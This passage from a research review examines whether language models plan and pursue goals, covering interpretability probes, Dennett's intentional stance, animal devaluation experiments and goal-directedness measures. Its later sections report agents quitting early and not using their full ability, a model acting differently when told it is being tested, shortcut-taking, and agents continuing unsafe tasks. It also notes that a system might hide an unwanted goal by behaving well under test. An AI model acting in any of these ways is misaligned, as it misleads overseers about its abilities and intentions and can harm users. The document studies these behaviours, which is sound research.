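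But steering a model at the last word of the first line is much like replacing that word in the poem, and any model that can rhyme will respond to a new word. Intervening at the line break is a better test of whether the model has already chosen a rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, did this with 14 models of up to 70 billion weights from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. Yet when they copied in activations there from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B adopted the new rhyme, in up to 63 per cent of lines. The other 13, including Llama-3.1-70B, hardly ever did, and kept relying on the rhyme word in the first line. They carried information about the coming rhyme at the line break without using it, as we would expect if the by-product objection is right.

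Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, but in Gemma-3-27B they traced the effect to five attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Maar and colleagues also found a clear effect at the line break in the smaller Gemma 2 9B, so size alone doesn't explain which models plan at that point. Very small models seem not to plan there. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four models with at most 2.6 billion weights. Injecting a word at the line break made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin thinks this limits how far the Haiku result generalises but doesn't refute it.

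Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard. They count something as a plan only if it makes the model write both a particular later word and a context that suits it. In their simplest test, Qwen-3 models continued "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. The smallest models always wrote "a", while the one with 14 billion weights usually wrote "an". Suppressing that model's features for "accountant", which it had not yet written, made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed, making such features five times as strong made "an" much more likely.

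Hanna and Ameisen found much less evidence of planning in couplets. When they steered the 14-billion-weight model, it produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen-3 models. The results may differ because the two teams measured preparation differently. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it filled in the last word, so it could produce the new rhyme whatever words came before. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering, which seems a more sensitive test of whether the second line itself leads up to the rhyme.

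### Plans and by-products in longer text

In ordinary prose, information about upcoming words fades quickly the further ahead they are. Ma and Rui's probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also reports a sharp decline with distance when models generate random samples.

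A plan for a story might concern events rather than particular words. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four open models write 2,000 stories. Another model divided the stories into events and labelled each by whether something changed within a character, between characters or in the world around them. Probes predicted these labels at least four events ahead better than guesses based on how common each label was.

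The researchers then trained rival predictors that could see only the text of the story so far. The probes clearly beat these predictors for the next event, but not for later events, so most of the apparent foresight could have come from the text already written. Steering OLMo, one of the four models, towards events between characters changed how often such events occurred in its stories. Steering didn't work in Gemma, even though Gemma's activations were the easiest to read.

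### How far a single forward pass can look ahead

Some earlier evidence of look-ahead came from networks that play games. Ma and Rui cite a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues that found learned look-ahead in a chess-playing network, and Arghal and colleagues cite similar findings for networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Each of these networks practises a single game in which looking ahead directly improves play. At least one of the Sokoban networks is also recurrent, meaning that it can run the same layers repeatedly and could use those repetitions to search. A language model, by contrast, runs each layer only once per token.

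Researchers have used a simple path-finding task to measure how much a language model can do in that single pass. Several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The model is given a list of the connections and a target, which is the point at the end of one branch, and must immediately name the first point on that branch. Suppose the branches are S–A–B–C and S–D–E–F, and the target is F. Nothing about A or D by itself shows which is right, so the model has to work back from F to E to D.

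Bachmann and Nagarajan reported in 2024 that transformers, the type of network behind language models, completely failed to learn this task from next-token prediction. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) found that they can learn it if the branches are short. A tiny transformer trained from scratch reached three steps, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4 reached seven with examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off. These figures count any performance clearly above chance as success. In the tiny transformer, attention concentrated on the path from the target back to the centre, which suggests that it was tracing the route.

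The limit seems to come mainly from training. Models that had learned five-step problems could solve some eight-step problems, but models trained only on eight-step problems never did better than chance. Saparov and colleagues had earlier trained small transformers on a mixture of short and long problems, and these models reached at least 15 steps. A network can therefore carry out longer computations than it is likely to learn when training rewards only the final answer.

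Tracing a route backwards involves little search, though. Only one connection leads back from F towards the centre, and only one from E, so the network never has to choose between candidates. The experiments show that a forward pass can work backwards from a target over several steps, but not that it scores alternatives.

### Search in written reasoning

Writing out the steps removes most of this limit. When Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained models to write out the route backwards, they solved 20-step problems, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates.

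This would matter less if the text merely reported an answer the model had already found. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for this by probing for the final answer throughout the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on the tasks. One task was to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probes' accuracy stayed near chance until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90 per cent. On easier questions, a rough signal of the answer was often present from the start.

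For tasks with many steps, then, models appear to use the text they write to reach their answers. Counting digits isn't a search, but both require building on intermediate results. The evidence for search spread over many forward passes is stronger than the evidence for search within one. Written reasoning may not always work this way, however. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models often wrote explanations to justify it.

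Models that reason in text can also search badly. Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the grid until the model came close to them. GPT-OSS-20B and the more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking both backtracked needlessly and moved towards dead ends they had already seen. Their written reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next step and rarely with where they had been.

### Whether hard tasks require search

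The dialogue *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"* gives another argument for search, one that doesn't depend on looking inside models. In it, LessWrong users habryka and dxu discuss when a system needs to reason from outcomes. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. In more complex environments, dxu argues, there are so many possible routes that it is easier to specify the outcome than every step. Reasoning from the outcome will then generally beat rules, unless it takes too much computation, and the best approach will usually combine the two.

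Like Millidge, habryka doubts that a search fits easily into a forward pass, because most search is recurrent. Five years earlier, habryka would have expected rules for choosing the next step to fail long before AI came close to solving Olympiad maths problems, but language models trained on next-token prediction had got surprisingly far. dxu offers AlphaZero as a counterexample. This game-playing program has a network that learns to imitate the results of an explicit search. The network outputs only probabilities for the next move, but it probably has to look further ahead to imitate the search well.

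The argument from hard tasks seems sound for whole systems. AI systems have since solved Olympiad problems, but they generally reason at length in text first, so any search may happen in that text rather than inside the network.

Pretraining may also put little pressure on a network to plan. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model fails to predict "an" before "accountant" during pretraining, the training text supplies the "an" anyway, so the model never has to finish a sentence it has begun badly. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own words, so they suggest it may face more pressure to plan. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models trained to follow instructions than in the same models after pretraining alone. This fits the suggestion, although training to follow instructions doesn't always include reinforcement learning.

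## What "goal-directed" should mean

A system might pursue a goal without searching for ways to reach it, so the shortage of evidence for search inside language models doesn't settle whether they have goals. That depends on what counts as having a goal, which philosophers and psychologists define differently even for people and rats. The same machine can have a goal under one definition but not under another.

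### Goals that predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from the thing's material and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes that it will do what its makers built it to do, as people do when they rely on an alarm clock without knowing whether springs or chips drive it. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

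Someone playing against a chess computer can't trace its circuits, but can predict that it won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position are worth considering, so the intentional stance narrows the options even when it can't single one out.

Dennett argues that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably, and in quantity, really does have beliefs and desires. Even a thermostat has them in a minimal way. A lectern doesn't, because crediting it with a desire to stay at the centre of the civilised world only predicts that it won't move, which we already knew.

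By this standard, many agents built from language models have goals. Someone who watches an agent run a failing test can predict, without knowing anything about its weights, that it will read the error message, edit the code and run the test again. The prediction holds across programming languages and however the agent words the edit. It is less clear that a single forward pass has a goal. Saying that it "wants to predict the next token" adds little to the design stance, which assumes that the network does what its developers trained it to do.

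### Goals as inner causes

On a rival view, a goal is a state inside the system that causes its behaviour. Dennett compares this view to how we think about viruses, where symptoms are evidence of an infection but whether someone is infected depends on what is inside their body. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's goal as what it searches for internally, which is a version of this view. Dennett suspects that brains do contain states that roughly match the beliefs we ascribe to people, but he treats this as a separate empirical claim. Someone could doubt it and still accept that ascribing beliefs predicts what people do.

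The two views disagree about the driverless car that follows a table of turns towards town D. The car has a modest goal by Dennett's standard, because assuming that it wants to reach D predicts its turns from every town. The inner-cause view implies that it has no goal, since nothing in the car or the table compares D with anything else. But Dennett's prediction fails when the road from B to D closes, because the car still drives to B.

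The two views converge as predictions have to cover more situations. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *grokking the intentional stance* argues that an account of a system's goals will hold up in new situations only if it matches what produces the behaviour. Dennett makes a similar point by imagining a thermostat that can also see people shivering, reason about geography and shop for fuel. Few internal designs could do all that, so predicting its behaviour successfully would tell us a good deal about how it works inside.

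The difference still matters if a system has a reason to hide its goal. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with an unwanted goal might behave well in a test because doing so serves that goal. Someone who predicted its future behaviour from the test alone would ascribe the wrong goal to it.

### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists have a more practical test. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, they count an action as goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its outcome and the animal wants that outcome at the time. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) defines a habit as an action triggered by a cue that was present when the action earned a reward, whatever the outcome is worth now. To tell the two apart, researchers use outcome devaluation: they make the outcome worthless after training and see whether the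 action stops.

Adams and Dickinson reported the first such experiment in 1981, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the experiment. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The researchers then gave some of the rats pellets together with an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill, until they ate fewer pellets. Other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When the rats could press the lever again, the first group pressed it less than the second.

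The lever delivered no pellets during this final test, so the rats could not learn by pressing it that it now brought something unpleasant. A rat could press less only by combining what it knew about the lever with what it had since learned about the pellets. Extensively trained rats tend to keep pressing in such a test, but according to *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019), they stop quickly if pressing delivers the devalued food.

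During training, the two kinds of rat can behave the same way, and "It wants sucrose" predicts the lever-pressing of both. Only changing how much the rats value sucrose reveals the difference. The test therefore creates situations in which Dennett's method of prediction can fail.

The result can even differ between two steps of one task. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to get sugar water by performing two actions in order, pulling a chain and pressing a lever. After a single bout of illness, the rats performed the second action less but the first about as much as before. In another experiment, they also performed the first action less if they had tasted the sugar water again before the test. So it may be a mistake to ask whether a whole sequence of behaviour is goal-directed.

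Failing the test doesn't prove that an action is a habit, either. Balleine and Dezfouli note that an animal might keep pressing because it is confused, has forgotten which action earns what, or can't combine what it knows with what it wants. In people, habits are hard to produce in the laboratory. Schulz and Scheuber cite five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to create them through very long training. *Bad habits–good goals?*, a meta-analysis, places responses on a continuum between habit and goal-directed control.

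### Devaluation for a language model

A single sentence can tell a language model that an outcome is worthless or has already happened. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes a test of this kind. When a user asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, it told the user to call the emergency number. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on the way, it stopped urging the call. They concluded from this that GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user.

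GPT-4 behaved as a goal-directed adviser would, but it may only have been continuing text in a plausible way. People write different things to someone who is waiting for an ambulance, so a model that only continued text would probably change its answer too. This explanation doesn't apply to the rats, which had never read about rats that go off sucrose. Schulz and Scheuber regard this kind of extrapolation from training text as the most important alternative to rule out when an experiment on a language model seems to reveal a process that people share.

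They propose a devaluation experiment to address this problem. Researchers would use rewards to train two identical copies of an agent to respond to certain cues, one briefly and the other at length. They would then devalue the outcome, either by telling the copies or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without comment, and test both copies without feedback. If only the heavily trained copy kept responding, that would look like habit. But text about habits describes this pattern, so the researchers would also test an untrained copy that had only read an account of the training. If that copy also kept responding, the result could have come from the description alone.

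Even then, Schulz and Scheuber think that behaviour would be weak evidence, because a model can solve such simple tasks in many ways. They would put more weight on a test that switches off the pathway inside the network linking the cue directly to the response. If the agent then stopped working for the worthless outcome, habit had been overriding its knowledge of the goal. The test works only if researchers can find such a pathway.

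The experiment is still a proposal, but some existing results resemble devaluation. In Arghal and colleagues' grid world, removing the door made the key worthless, yet the model sometimes still fetched it, as expected of a habit. But Schulz and Scheuber cite a study in which GPT-3, in a text-based choice task, showed signs of planning with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes.

### A formula for goal-directedness

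*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness. A system scores highly for an outcome if assuming that it optimises that outcome predicts its behaviour much better than chance does. In the paper's running example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is before it moves.

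The calculation starts with a causal model, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which. The three variables here are the cheese's position, the mouse's move and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The cheese's position influences the move, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The researchers then treat the move as a decision and suppose that the mouse has a utility function, which gives each outcome a value: +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

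The next step is to work out how a mouse with this utility function would behave. A perfect one would always go to the cheese, but a mouse can want cheese and still make mistakes. So for every average utility that a mouse could achieve, the researchers take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids adding any other assumptions about the mouse. With a single decision, these noisy-optimal policies have the form

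probability of a move = e^(β × utility of that move) ÷ (the sum of the same term over all possible moves)

The number β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At β = 0, the mouse moves at random, and as β grows, its probability of moving towards the cheese approaches 1. At β = 0.69, the term is 2 for moving towards the cheese and 0.5 for moving away, so the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.8.

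Finally, the researchers pick the β that best predicts what the real mouse does and compare it with guessing:

score = average of ln(predicted probability of the move made) − ln(1 ÷ number of possible moves)

Suppose the real mouse goes to the cheese with a probability of 0.8. The best β is 0.69, which predicts exactly that probability. The average log probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A higher β that predicted 0.9 would overestimate the probability and score only 0.15. The score is measured in nats, as in language-model training, because it is the amount by which an observer's cross-entropy loss falls when the observer assumes that the mouse is after the cheese.

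| Probability of going to the cheese | Best β | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0 | minus infinity | 0.69 |

Oddly, at the bottom of the table, a mouse that always flees from the cheese scores as high as one that always goes to it. This is because MacDermott and colleagues allow negative values of β, so their score measures how unlikely it is that a mouse gets or misses the cheese by accident, but not whether it is trying to get the cheese or avoid it. They mention that one could give worse-than-chance behaviour a negative score. That seems advisable for evaluating AI, since otherwise an assistant that always sabotaged a task would score the same as one that always completed it.

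They also prove that nothing can be goal-directed towards an outcome it can't affect. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to feed the mouse, regardless of where it goes. Every way of moving then has the same average utility. The noisy-optimal predictions are as random as possible for a given utility, so here they are no better than chance, and the score is 0 even for a mouse that always turns left.

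The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best possible behaviour in a small grid with a cliff, where wind sometimes pushed the agent off course. As they widened the target from one square to four, the score for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more ways of behaving would succeed, which made success weaker evidence of trying. When their algorithm instead searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal narrower than the full target predicted its moves better.

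### A predictor has no influence on its training text

MacDermott and colleagues don't analyse pretraining, so applying their definitions to it is an inference, but a fairly direct one. The causal model needs a prompt, the language model's output, the next token in the recorded text, and the loss. The prompt influences the output, and the output and the recorded token together determine the loss. The output doesn't influence the recorded token, because the text existed before training began.

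In the earlier example, 70 per cent of texts continue the prompt with answer A and the rest with B. Suppose the predictor can only give A a probability of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, which keeps the number of decisions finite. A well-trained predictor always chooses 0.7, because it has the lowest average loss of the five.

| Variable taken as the goal | Can the output affect it? | Score of a predictor that always chooses 0.7 |
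|---|---|---|
| The recorded token | No | 0 |
| The loss on that token | Yes | 1.61, the maximum |
| The output itself | Yes, trivially | 1.61, as for any output that never varies |

Whether a predictor in pretraining is goal-directed depends on which variable is treated as the goal. It can't be directed at the text, so it can't be trying to make the text come out one way rather than another. But it gets the highest possible goal-directedness score with respect to its loss. That score doesn't support the claim that the network searches for outputs with a low loss, because a stored list of the right probabilities would get the same score. A predictor that always chose 0.1, the worst of the five options, would also score 1.61.

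MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn against the third choice. If the possible goals include every way of valuing a system's own actions, any system that acts predictably gets the maximum score, so they think measuring a language model against the text it outputs would reveal little.

The causal model changes when people use the finished predictor. It no longer includes the recorded token or the loss, but software now adds a chosen token to the text, a user may read it, and an agent's command may change a file. The predictor's output can affect all of these, so the rule about influence no longer forces the score to be 0. Whether the predictor is goal-directed towards any of them depends on how it behaves.

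### Empty grids, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use variations on the mouse example to argue against this and similar measures. In the first, the grid contains no cheese, so no way of moving is better than any other. They argue that wandering at random then becomes indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and that any agent would therefore count as directed towards anything it cannot influence.

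The formula gives such a mouse a score of 0, which seems to answer the objection. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available in an empty grid, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed. They are right that the score is ambiguous, since a mouse that ignores cheese in front of it and a hungry mouse looking for cheese where there is none both score 0. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score may reflect a lack of evidence rather than a lack of goals. Reporting the highest score that any behaviour could have achieved would remove much of the ambiguity. That would be 0.69 for the first mouse and 0 for the second, which would need to be tested in a grid with cheese.

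The next variation replaces the mouse with a stone. A stone can't move, so its behaviour is both random and optimal. The formula treats it the same way as Dennett's lectern. Because staying still is the stone's only option, a random guess already predicts its behaviour with certainty, and no hypothesis about what the stone wants can improve on that. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the rule about influence may deal with stones.

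They think the measure might not handle a mouse that is next to a black hole and falls in whichever way it moves. They argue that whether the mouse "affects" this outcome depends on how one draws the model. If someone draws an arrow from the move to the outcome, the rule as MacDermott and colleagues state it wouldn't apply. The formula would still give 0, because every move has the same utility and the only noisy-optimal behaviour is random. The score may be positive if the outcome is instead how quickly the mouse falls in.

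*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares what a system achieves with what its abilities would allow. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this measure might handle the stone and the black hole. It also addresses a more serious gap in the formula, which doesn't distinguish a lack of ability from inconsistent pursuit of a goal. A mouse that always wants cheese but misjudges its position a fifth of the time scores 0.19, the same as a mouse with perfect senses that wanders at random two-fifths of the time.

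### How finely to describe a goal

A harder objection is that we may not be able to say exactly what the goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want the cheese now or be happy to save it for later. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that one can always add another condition to a goal, and that there is no general way to tell whether the agent has the longer goal or the shorter one.

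Often, though, researchers can set up a situation in which two descriptions predict different behaviour. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a nutrition drink in one flavour. Before some tests they could drink their fill of that flavour, and before others, a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for, although they drank similar amounts of both. The description "it wants that flavour" predicts this difference, but "it wants food" doesn't.

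Sometimes no difference appears because the goals are linked. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if moving can reduce the mouse's hunger only by getting it the cheese, the mouse is at least as goal-directed towards getting cheese as towards ending its hunger. Finding out more would require breaking the link, for instance by feeding the mouse first. If two descriptions make the same predictions in every possible situation, no practical question seems to depend on choosing between them.

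Rajcic and Søgaard expect the search for goals inside a neural network to fail for other reasons. Different networks can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for anything yellow. This criticism is aimed mainly at *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), in which Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on the activations of a Llama 2 model. The classifiers could detect whether fine-tuning had used the loss on every token or on only a few, a difference Xu and Rivera treat as a stand-in for goal-directedness. The result may show only that different training leaves different traces in the activations.

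As evidence, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given a network's weights couldn't tell which task it had learned. But Xu and Rivera used activations rather than weights, so the experiment doesn't test their method. It also doesn't rule out the kind of probing that Arghal and colleagues used.

### Two mice

In the last variation, two mice can each smell the cheese and observe the other's decision. Each decision now influences the other, so the arrows form a loop, which these causal models don't allow. Game theory offers ways round this, but they assume that the mice are either cooperating or competing, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Interpretation is also a problem, because if one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing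 or has a poor sense of smell.

A defender could break the loop by drawing the events in order, so that each mouse responds to the other's previous move. To score one mouse, the researcher could treat the other's strategy as part of the surroundings. This gives a definite score, but the researcher has to measure again if the second mouse changes its strategy. That is a serious practical limit for language models, which talk to people and to other models. MacDermott and colleagues also admit that they need to be able to try out different behaviour in the system's surroundings, and that the calculation may be unmanageable for anything large.

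### Whether the measurement can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score only describes how well a formal model fits a system. They think this follows from Dennett's view, since several interpretations of a system can be equally valid. Xu and Rivera also take the intentional stance to mean, roughly, that there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is a goal-directed agent. Dennett's later writing gives this reading some support. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a 1987 passage in which Dennett sketches an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, beliefs and desires don't exist.

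In *True Believers*, however, Dennett rejects this reading. We are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it succeeds is "perfectly objective". He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. If they don't notice that many other finger movements would have placed the same order, they have missed a real pattern. Two interpretations may sometimes work equally well, but whether they do is also a matter of fact.

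This seems the better position. A score depends on the researcher's choice of variables, the candidate goals and the situations the system faces. Once these are fixed, two researchers who apply the formula correctly will get the same number, whatever they think of the system. A car's speed likewise depends on what we measure it against, and we don't usually conclude that speed is subjective. Rajcic and Søgaard do establish that no system has a single score independent of these choices. They mainly ask researchers to make their assumptions prominent and use the measures in suitable settings, and they don't regard the existing measures as fundamentally misguided.

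Someone who thinks of goals as inner causes will want more than a behavioural measure, and MacDermott and colleagues are sympathetic. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if an early choice leads them into different surroundings. Knowing the algorithm a network has learned might reveal which variables it is really tracking, but the researchers consider behavioural methods more practical for now.

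A claim that a language model pursues a goal needs to specify the outcome and the situations in which that outcome is supposed to predict what the model does. The most informative situations are those in which the likely candidate goals predict different behaviour. For example, as long as the tests are correct, we would expect a coding agent to make the same edits whether its goal is to pass the tests or to produce a working program. Someone would have to give it a faulty test to find out which goal predicts its behaviour.

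## Whether models use their full ability toward a given goal

Giving a coding agent a faulty test may show which goal it pursues, but neither the test nor the agent's success rate shows how hard it tries. An able agent might fix three bugs and leave two others it could have fixed, while a weaker one works for hours and fixes only one. The formula from MacDermott and colleagues has the same limitation, since a mouse that misjudges where the cheese is can score the same as one that often wanders off. To tell the two mice apart, we need to know what each could have done.

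### Measuring effort against ability

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities to achieve the goal it was given:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (achievable score − random score)

The actual score is the model's average result on a task, and the random score is the result of choosing actions at random. The achievable score is the best average the model could reach with its measured abilities. A model that uses its abilities fully gets 1, and one that does no better than chance gets 0. A negative value means the model did worse than chance, and a value above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

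Suppose two models each have to build the tallest tower they can from two of four blocks. These numbers are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Random score | 15.0 cm | 15.0 cm |
| Actual score | 16.2 cm | 15.9 cm |
| Achievable score | 17.0 cm | 16.0 cm |
| Goal-directedness | 1.2 ÷ 2.0 = 0.6 | 0.9 ÷ 1.0 = 0.9 |

Model A builds taller towers, but Model B is more goal-directed because it does nearly as well as it can.

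Nobody can observe the achievable score directly, so Everitt and colleagues simulate it. They first give the model a smaller task on its own, such as estimating the height of one block, and record its errors. The simulation then adds errors drawn from this record to the true heights of the blocks and builds a tower from the two that seem tallest. If the true heights are 9.0, 8.5 and 8.0 cm and the errors are −0.8, +0.1 and +0.4, the estimates are 8.2, 8.6 and 8.4 cm. The simulation therefore picks the second and third blocks and builds a tower of 16.5 cm instead of 17.5. The average score over 10,000 rounds shows how well the model would do if it estimated heights as carefully as it did in the smaller task.

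### Stacking blocks

The experiments took place in a text-based world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure any block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm for one reading, 0.4 cm for the average of four and 0.2 cm for the average of sixteen.

One task was to build the tallest two-block tower after measuring the blocks. In another, the model knew the heights and had to say how to split all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. With five blocks, there are only 15 possible splits. A third task also required building the two towers, and the software replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined measuring, planning and building.

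Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per setting. Most did not use their full ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that involved measuring.

Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most models also failed to arrange the blocks optimally, so they weren't just measuring more efficiently. Taking fewer measurements can be sensible, since a builder doesn't need the exact height of a block that is obviously short. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, took three more readings of the two that seemed tallest, and built the best tower. But in a run of the combined task, it measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take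 multiple measurements, and went ahead without them, and the resulting towers were not the best possible.

Similarly, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when given the arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The ranking also broadly matched how many measurements they took when measuring was the only task, and how readily most of them rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This suggests that effort is partly a stable trait of a model. Encouragement also had some effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it did much worse than its measured abilities allowed.

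The length of the conversation was not the main reason the models did worse on the whole task. When the researchers had the Gemini models do the smaller tasks one after another in a single conversation, the models still generally did better than on the whole task. If a model also used less than its full ability on the smaller tasks, the researchers would underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness.

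### Agents that stop early

These results describe models from spring 2025, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because those models often made up the environment's replies. Later evidence comes mainly from agents given hours to work on engineering problems. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 665 runs by seven models on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Each run is scored on its best submission, so continuing to work can't lower the score. Yet agents chose to stop in 66 per cent of runs, typically after about a third of their time.

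To estimate what these agents missed by stopping, Zheng and colleagues looked at runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that point but kept going. By the deadline, those runs had gained an average of another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 points on a second benchmark, FrontierSWE. Agents might be more likely to continue when they have a promising idea, which could inflate these gains, but matching runs more closely on recent progress gave similar results on AutoLab.

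The same data show a difference between ability and effort. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically used only 21 per cent of the time available. They made the least progress of the seven models per hour available, but the most per hour worked. Progress is usually fastest early in a run, so the second measure favours models that stop early. However, the two still ranked first and third when Zheng and colleagues compared all seven over the same early period.

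More recent models also miss possible improvements if they stop early. In *Infrathon*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 12 or 24 hours to speed up the software and hardware routines that AI systems run on. The software prompted any agent that tried to finish early to keep working. In 135 of 150 runs, the agent improved its best score in the second half of its time. Zheng and colleagues report that, in three selected runs, agents that had declared themselves finished raised their scores by 7 to 25 per cent when pushed to continue.

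Telling an agent to persist doesn't always help. Azam's *Fable 5 vs. GPT-5.6 Sol on an NP-Hard Problem* (2026) reports one person's test of both models' built-in goal mode on a single network-design problem. The mode changed how the agents searched, which sometimes led to a better solution and sometimes led them to spend longer on a bad idea.

### The forbidden calculator

In November 2026, Goodhart Labs, which tests whether AI agents cheat, reported a result that separates effort from ability without any simulation. Goodhart Labs gave Claude Fable 5.2 hard mental arithmetic, and in some runs a calculator was available but forbidden. The model rarely used the calculator, but it stopped within three minutes in 12 of the 17 runs where one was available, compared with 6 of the 19 where none was.

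The model was the same in both conditions, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the difference. Someone who wanted the right answer by any means would have used the calculator, and someone who wanted it within the rules would have ignored the calculator and worked just as long as before, but Fable 5.2 mostly did neither. The sample is small, however, and a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 4 per cent of the time if the calculator made no difference.

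The model may also have treated the calculator as a sign that it was being tested for honesty. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that the model took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs in another Goodhart Labs environment. This fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.2 took the arithmetic for an honesty test, it might have treated avoiding the calculator as most of the task. This is a conjecture, and peralice describes the findings as very tentative.

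### Agents that carry on too long

Other experiments seem to support the view that models pursue goals relentlessly. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-use agents on tasks where carrying on was unsafe, unreasonable or impossible. On average, the agents showed an intention to carry on anyway in 80.8 per cent of cases. The lowest rate was 63.3 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.

This is evidence that agents can pursue a request too single-mindedly, which is different from using their full ability to fulfil it. An agent can ignore every reason not to do something and still do it carelessly. For example, deleting the wrong files when asked to tidy a folder takes no more effort than asking the user first.

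Agents also waste effort on tasks that are going badly. *BAGEN* (2026) found that they recognise impossible tasks late and remain too optimistic. Stopping them as soon as they predicted failure would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens spent on failed attempts, and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

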